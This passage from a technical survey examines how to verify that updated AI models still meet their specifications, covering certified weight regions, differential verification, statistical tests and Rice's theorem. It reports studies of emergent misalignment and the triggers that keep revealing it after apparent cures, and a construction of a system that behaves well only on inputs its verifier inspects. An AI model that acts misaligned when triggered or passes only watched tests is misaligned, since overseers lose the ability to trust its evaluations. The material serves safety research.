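Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this explanation. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Closer questions drew more malicious answers afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Switching the same content between advice and code formats lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets, and removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure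 code worsened misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts its alignment scores afterwards. If such predictions prove reliable, developers could use them to choose which areas to retest after a narrow revision.

One remedy is to stop training earlier. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before Schreiber and Goldstein could detect any misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. But with prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, the early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one.

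Further training on good examples also seems to suppress the misalignment, and Wang and colleagues needed only 200 of them. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery was largely due to a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Dubiński and colleagues found that some apparent cures leave the problem in place for prompts that resemble the training data. They diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual test questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code:

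| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained with such prompts even after 10,000 good examples. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data also gave misaligned answers when the test question mentioned an educational purpose.

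Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training data an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable there. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which it cut the rate from about 20% to 3%. Dubiński and colleagues found that the added instruction can then trigger the behaviour, as can a similarly worded instruction with the opposite meaning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites other tests in which the method made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

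These remedies still help, because they often reduce misalignment even when the trigger is present. But a company that retrains its assistant and finds no problems in its standard tests has learned only how the assistant behaves in the contexts it tested.

### When readers disagree about what a goal permits

So far, the written objective has had a definite meaning, but developers of language models often write objectives in ordinary language, in documents called model specifications or constitutions. A refinement test compares two sets of permitted behaviours, and such a document may not determine even one set.

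Suppose the old purchasing goal is "order desks at a reasonable price", and the company replaces "a reasonable price" with "at most €400". One manager had taken "reasonable" to mean at most €500, and another at most €300. The revision refines the old goal as the first manager understood it, but not as the second did.

Adding a clause can cause the same trouble. A new requirement can't widen a formal goal, because the rest of the goal keeps its meaning. In ordinary language, a new requirement may change how people interpret the rest. If the company adds "desks must last ten years", the second manager may decide that €450 is now a reasonable price, and so allow an order she would have ruled out before.

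Clauses can also conflict. A document that requires two incompatible things is infeasible, like the merged goal for unlisted items. If readers are instead meant to balance the clauses, the permitted set depends on how much weight each reader gives each clause.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values to look for such problems. Twelve models from four companies diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. The researchers then had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed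 least.

In some of these cases, the instructions conflicted directly. For a request that might be either dangerous or legitimate research, answering could break the safety rules, while refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions". In others, the judges disagreed about what the document meant. A parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One judge accepted it because it contained no false statements, while another rejected it because it left out established science. Across 5,000 answers, the judges' agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The models and the specification date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current versions.

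In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues found similar disagreement about individual rules. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution for Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked five open models whether real conversations complied with each. The models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for the rule "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) mentions another study in which interpreters of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

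### Rewriting a clause

He and colleagues also tested whether rewording a rule makes its meaning clearer. They had one model judge each conversation under 12 reading strategies taken from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose. If P(y) is the share of strategies that lead to verdict y, the disagreement is

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

D is zero when all the strategies give the same verdict. A second model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that lowered D. In a longer rule that also covers reputation and property, changing "respect everyone's privacy" to "not infringe upon anyone's privacy" lowered average D from 0.345 to 0.096. The researchers measured this on 5,000 conversations that they had not used to choose the wording.

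Making a rule clearer doesn't necessarily make it narrower. One wording of a rule in the study requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, and another requires it not to "promote or condone" torture. Read literally, the second wording permits a soup recipe and the first doesn't, although most of the seven people who checked the selected rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

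Telling all the judges to use the same reading strategy also tended to reduce disagreement. A company could therefore name one interpreter and one strategy and use them to compare the old and new documents. The result would hold only for that interpretation and, if the interpreter is a language model, only for the cases it has judged.

Even an agreed reading of a document doesn't determine what a model learns from it. To isolate the effect of a single clause, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) uses a separate short specification for each of 66 values, generates 5,000 training examples from each, and fine-tunes models on one value at a time. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies an earlier stage of training. It reports that exposing a model to documents about misaligned behaviour made it less aligned in similar settings, but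 that this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents were aligned or misaligned. A small change in training can therefore affect behaviour much more broadly than its author intended, as with insecure code, or have almost no effect.

### The written rule and the intended one

A document can also be clear and still not express what its author wants. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define the gap between written and intended rules as the set of situations and actions for which one permits the action and the other forbids it. They describe three common causes:

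- Readers take a list of examples to be complete.
- A general ban leaves out a valid exception.
- The wording links two things that should be independent. An airline's rule might offer compensation to passengers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel", although the airline meant to compensate anyone affected.

Refinement only removes behaviours, so it cannot close a gap where the written rule is too strict. It may close a gap where the rule is too loose, but it isn't guaranteed to.

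PolicyBank is a memory for customer-service agents that stores a more exact version of the rules for each tool. After each task, a second language model compares what the agent did with a developer's feedback and may add or revise an entry. Choi and colleagues tested it on airline and retail tasks where the expected action conflicted with the written rules. The table shows how often the agents passed new tasks built around the same gaps:

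| Agent and domain | Without memory | With PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 78% |

The feedback has to be informative. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on the airline tasks when its memory received only a pass or fail for each one, and 90% with a clarification written by a person. The intended rules in this test come from places where an existing benchmark's expected answers contradict its own documents. Others treat such contradictions as mistakes to correct, so the results show that agents can learn rules from feedback, but not that any real airline wanted these rules.

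A useful revision may fail the refinement test. In one example, the written rule allowed insured customers a full refund if they cancelled for health or weather reasons, while the intended rule also covered other unforeseen circumstances. After the first correction, PolicyBank's entry became so broad that the agent cancelled a flight for a customer who had simply chosen not to travel. A second correction limited the entry to unforeseen reasons. The final entry refines the overly broad one but not the original, because the original ruled out some of the refunds that the final entry allows.

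### What rules outside the model can guarantee

Nobody can read a permitted set from a model's weights, but a company can put explicit rules between the model and its tools. Solvers such as Cedar's can compare two versions of these rules, and a monitor such as ContrAgent can enforce the new version whatever the model has learned. The assistant that learned to buy the cheapest item would still propose the unapproved €250 desk, but the monitor would block the order.

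This protection covers actions that pass through the monitor and that its rules can describe. It doesn't cover bad advice in a chat, a request that the assistant ignores, or a poor choice among permitted orders. It also doesn't correct the rules. Choi and colleagues point out that enforcement systems treat the specification as complete and correct, so they enforce its mistakes too. An airline that enforced the original insurance rule this way would refuse the missing refunds every time, even if its agent had learned what the airline meant.

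## Comparing a neural network before and after an update

Suppose the assistant runs on a neural network, and the company retrains it for the €300 cap. The company cannot read either network's learned goal from its weights, but it can compare the networks themselves. It can ask whether the new network meets the old specification, or whether the new network makes the same decisions as the old one. These questions can have different answers, as they do here under the original €500 goal:

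| Only offers available | Old network | New network | Same decision? | Does the old goal permit the new decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at €200 and €400 | buys at €400 | buys at €200 | no | yes |
| Unapproved at €250 | buys it | buys it | yes | no |
| Approved at €600 | buys it | declines | no | yes |

In the second row, the new network copies an old mistake. In the third, it corrects one.

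Let S be the set of behaviours the specification allows, T the set the old network can produce, and T' the set the new one can produce. If T ⊆ S and T' ⊆ T, then T' ⊆ S. But a deterministic network gives one fixed answer to each request, so T' ⊆ T holds only if both networks answer every request identically. Any useful update changes some answers, so methods that compare networks tolerate small differences or require agreement on only some requests.

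### Keeping the weights inside a certified region

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) starts from a specification, which is a minimum accuracy on a set of examples with correct answers. Given a trained network, the method computes a range for each weight such that every network whose weights stay within these ranges meets the specification. Together, the ranges form a box in the space of possible weights.

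A box contains infinitely many networks, so the method checks them all at once with interval arithmetic. Suppose a simple network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1, and accepts an offer if the score 2w₁ − w₂ is positive. If the box covers values of w₁ from 0.8 to 1.2 and w₂ from 0.5 to 1.5, the lowest score is 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, so every network in the box accepts the offer.

If the network has several layers, the program repeats this arithmetic for each one. It then checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct answer is higher than the highest possible score of every wrong answer. If it is, every network in the box gets that example right. The share of examples that pass is the box's certified accuracy.

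A search program looks for a large box by widening the ranges and adjusting a penalty for falling below the required accuracy. It uses a smooth approximation of accuracy during the search, then certifies the result with the real measure.

The guarantee holds whatever data and training method the company uses next, as long as it moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end. Suppose training proposes w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 1.2. The score would be 0, and the network would reject the offer. Moving w₁ back to 0.8, the lower end of its range, gives a score of 0.4, so the network still accepts the offer. If the network has learned several tasks, its weights must stay where the tasks' boxes overlap.

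The specification in these experiments is an average over a task, so an accuracy of 90% allows any tenth of the requests to go wrong, and these could include every request with an unapproved supplier. The certificate is a proof for the examples it counts but only an estimate for the rest of the task. With 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the certified accuracy must exceed the required accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points to allow for sampling error. Strictly, these examples should not be used to train the network or choose the box.

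The networks were also small. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, which learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. For colour photographs they used a larger network, ResNet18, but certified and updated only its final classifier. For language, they used fixed numerical representations of text from existing models and certified a single layer on top, which detected hate speech or classified sentiment. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original task, though accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower as a result.

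The method has trouble with large networks because the intervals become looser with each layer. A small range in an early layer can lead to a very wide range of final scores, so the search may allow almost no change to early weights. The largest box is not necessarily the most useful, since it may mainly allow changes to weights that hardly matter.

In one digit experiment, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a little data from that task to choose which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, with large differences between runs. A company that knows roughly what its next update is for can therefore get a much more useful box.

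### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification takes two networks and a region of inputs, such as every price from €100 to €500, and proves a limit on how far the networks' outputs can differ for any input in that region, including inputs that no tester would try.

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the results doesn't work well. As *ReluDiff* (2020) points out, this approach cannot even show that two identical networks agree, because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.1x, for x between 4 and 6. The old output lies between 8 and 12 and the new one between 8.4 and 12.6, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference anywhere from −3.6 to 4.6. The actual difference is 0.1x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

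*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) therefore tracks the difference itself. Its tool, VeryDiff, follows three quantities through the layers: the old network's values, the new network's values and the difference between them. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. VeryDiff represents each quantity as a zonotope, a shape that records how values depend on shared inputs.

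The networks use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a value has the same sign throughout the region, the calculation stays exact. If it could be positive or negative, VeryDiff adds an error term large enough to cover both cases. When the final bound is too loose to settle the question, a verifier can split the region and try again.

In eight of nine comparisons, VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast as existing tools at proving that two networks' outputs differ by less than a given amount. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, the European physics laboratory, its median speedup over a leading general-purpose verifier was more than 300-fold. The main application is pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. The method works best when the two networks have similar weights, as they often do after a small update.

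A bound on the difference does not always show that the networks choose the same answer. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that if no score changes by more than τ, the lead of one answer over the others changes by at most 2τ. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse the choice. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference gave no advantage for proving that two networks always agree. They propose requiring agreement only where a network is confident. Under this requirement, VeryDiff certified 327% more cases than the general-purpose verifier.

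The same margin rule can extend a proof about the old network to the new one. Suppose that, for every unapproved offer in some region, the old network scores "decline" at least 0.5 above any other option. If no score differs by more than 0.2 between the networks, "decline" still leads by at least 0.1, so the new network also declines. Closeness to the old network helps prove the specification here only because the old network was already proven to meet it. If the old network had scored "buy" highest by the same margin, the same calculation would show that the new one also buys.

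*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses the old proof in another way. It saves small sets of contradictory conditions that ruled out violations in the old network and tests whether they are still contradictory in the new one. This worked better after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, than after pruning, which can change how the neurons behave together. The overall speed may be unsatisfactory, according to the paper.

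### Estimating the rate of new failures

For a large language model, the company may have to rely on tests. Suppose it draws 3,000 requests independently from the assistant's normal work and finds no violations of the purchasing goal. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To get a 95% upper bound, we find the rate at which the probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

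p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

So the company can claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.1% of such requests lead to a violation. An assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day could still break the rules ten times a day, whereas inclusion would rule out every violation. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a violation.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of requests that the company sampled. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 requests involved an unapproved supplier. With no violations in those 30 tests, the upper bound for such requests is about 9.5%. If half of next month's requests involve unapproved suppliers, the overall violation rate could be nearly 5%, even though the assistant hasn't changed and the original calculation was correct.

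People often approve an update if testing finds no significant harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) show in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that this is dangerous because, with little data, almost any harm can fail to reach statistical significance, so a weaker test makes approval easier. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any loss of performance is smaller than a limit set in advance. Without enough evidence, the company keeps the old network.

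In one simulation, an update made a network's performance on one of 32 categories of input slightly worse than the limit allowed. The update passed the "no significant harm" rule in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. Reusing the same test data is also risky. Testing 100 harmful candidates on one dataset led to at least one approval in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of attempts, and in 3.0% with it. The drawback of this caution is that, in experiments with real images of digits, the test kept the old network every time because there was too little data to certify any update.

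*Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) combines a proof for each prediction with a statistical test. A learned component adjusts the old network's internal calculations without changing its weights. The system uses an adjusted prediction only if a checker proves that each answer's probability is at least e⁻ᴴ times its probability under the old network. Otherwise, it uses the old prediction.

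In the main experiment H was 1, so an answer had to keep at least about 37% of its old probability. If the old network gave "decline" a probability of 60%, the adjusted one could reduce it to 22% and give a different answer. The proof limits how far the system moves from the old network, even if the old network's answers were wrong.

The experiment used a network that classifies research papers partly by their citations. After the restricted update, the average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, rose by more than a preset tolerance in 12 of 2,048 trials, each covering 4,096 papers. The 95% upper bound on the rate of such trials is 0.95%. Without the restrictions, the same update exceeded the tolerance in 159 trials, and the bound was 8.81%.

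These figures depend on the number of papers in each trial. On development data, the bound for the restricted system rose from 1.01% with 4,096 papers per trial to 7.36% with 64, because individual errors average out less in smaller batches.

Other tests measure how often decisions change instead of how often they get worse. In Balachandran's method, DISCERN, people judge only the inputs on which two models disagree. If the models agree on an input, the update cannot have introduced a new failure there. But an update meant to change many decisions will produce many disagreements, so a limit on total disagreement would block it.

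*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) avoids this problem by having developers declare, before training, the region where they expect decisions to change. Its test then measures how many decisions changed outside that region. The region resembles the frame of a specification statement, except that a frame is binding and the test only estimates how often the update went beyond the region.

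When language models were updated for a particular subject or rule, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared region. A medical update to one model changed 9.9% of its decisions on non-medical questions. Its accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the disruption. As with emergent misalignment, a narrow change in training had effects well beyond its subject.

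Training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on ordinary, unlabelled requests reduced the problem considerably. For multiple-choice questions, Usama and Qadir could then certify, with a few hundred to a few thousand samples, that several kinds of update changed at most 5% of decisions outside the declared region. They could not certify any update for open-ended chat, where just processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses.

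This kind of certificate also counts improvements outside the declared region as unwanted changes. If the old assistant bought desks above the cap and the new one stopped, each corrected decision outside that region would count against the update.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The limits so far come from computing time, loose bounds and finite samples. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, sets a limit that faster computers cannot remove. It applies to properties of a program's behavior, such as "answers every request as the goal permits". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether the program has it.

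To see why, suppose a perfect verifier existed for the purchasing goal. Take any program M and input w, and build an assistant that handles each request as follows:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. If M stops, answer the request as a correct assistant would.

This assistant is correct if M stops on w and incorrect if M runs forever, because then it never answers. We could therefore use the verifier's verdict to determine whether M stops on w. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, so the perfect verifier cannot exist.

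The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that an assistant whose only instruction is "decline" never overspends. The theorem also allows a verifier that never approves an unsafe update but rejects some safe ones because it may answer "don't know", like Zhu and Wang's checker.

Restricted systems can also have complete verifiers. A ReLU network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so its computation always finishes. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two such networks always choose the same answer in a region is coNP-complete. An algorithm can therefore always settle the question, although every known one takes exponential time in the worst case. A simple monitor that checks the price of each order can be restricted in this way, unlike an agent that can write and run its own programs.

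### A claim that alignment cannot be verified

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws much broader conclusions in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that nobody can certify a truly general AI system as safe once it modifies itself, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem soundly to arbitrary programs and accepts that one can decide whether a fixed, finite system is safe, but the conclusions about updates don't follow from this.

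According to the central theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether an update will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. The theorem applies to update rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and under which a program that never answers remains unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the present program is safe, no algorithm can predict whether it will be safe after the update.

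The preprint's example contradicts this. "Safe" there means that a program answers every input, and the update makes the program stop answering any input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows the present program is safe can predict the result. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, however. For some other update rules, prediction is impossible in general, for instance if the new version's safety depends on whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

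The theorem also doesn't apply to an update rule that never makes a safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the result, but says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. A company could restrict updates by requiring a proof that each new version meets the old specification. The assistant could still learn about new suppliers every day while a fixed monitor blocks every order above €500, and the proof about the monitor would remain valid.

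Another theorem in the preprint shows that a system can pass every test and still misbehave on untested inputs. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs the verifier will inspect. This is a good reason not to treat a fixed set of tests as a proof. But the construction depends on knowing the inputs in advance, so it doesn't undermine the 0.1% bound if the company draws its 3,000 requests at random after training.

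Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can examine only a limited part of a system's behaviour. This is true of a verifier that runs the system on one input at a time. But VeryDiff calculates with the weights, and a finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs, just as one line of algebra shows that 2.1x − 2x is at most 0.6 for every x from 4 to 6.

The preprint also argues that supervision leads to an endless regress, because any adequate supervisor would itself be a general, self-modifying AI that needs a supervisor. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the company could let a powerful system search for the proof and use a small, unchanging program to check it.
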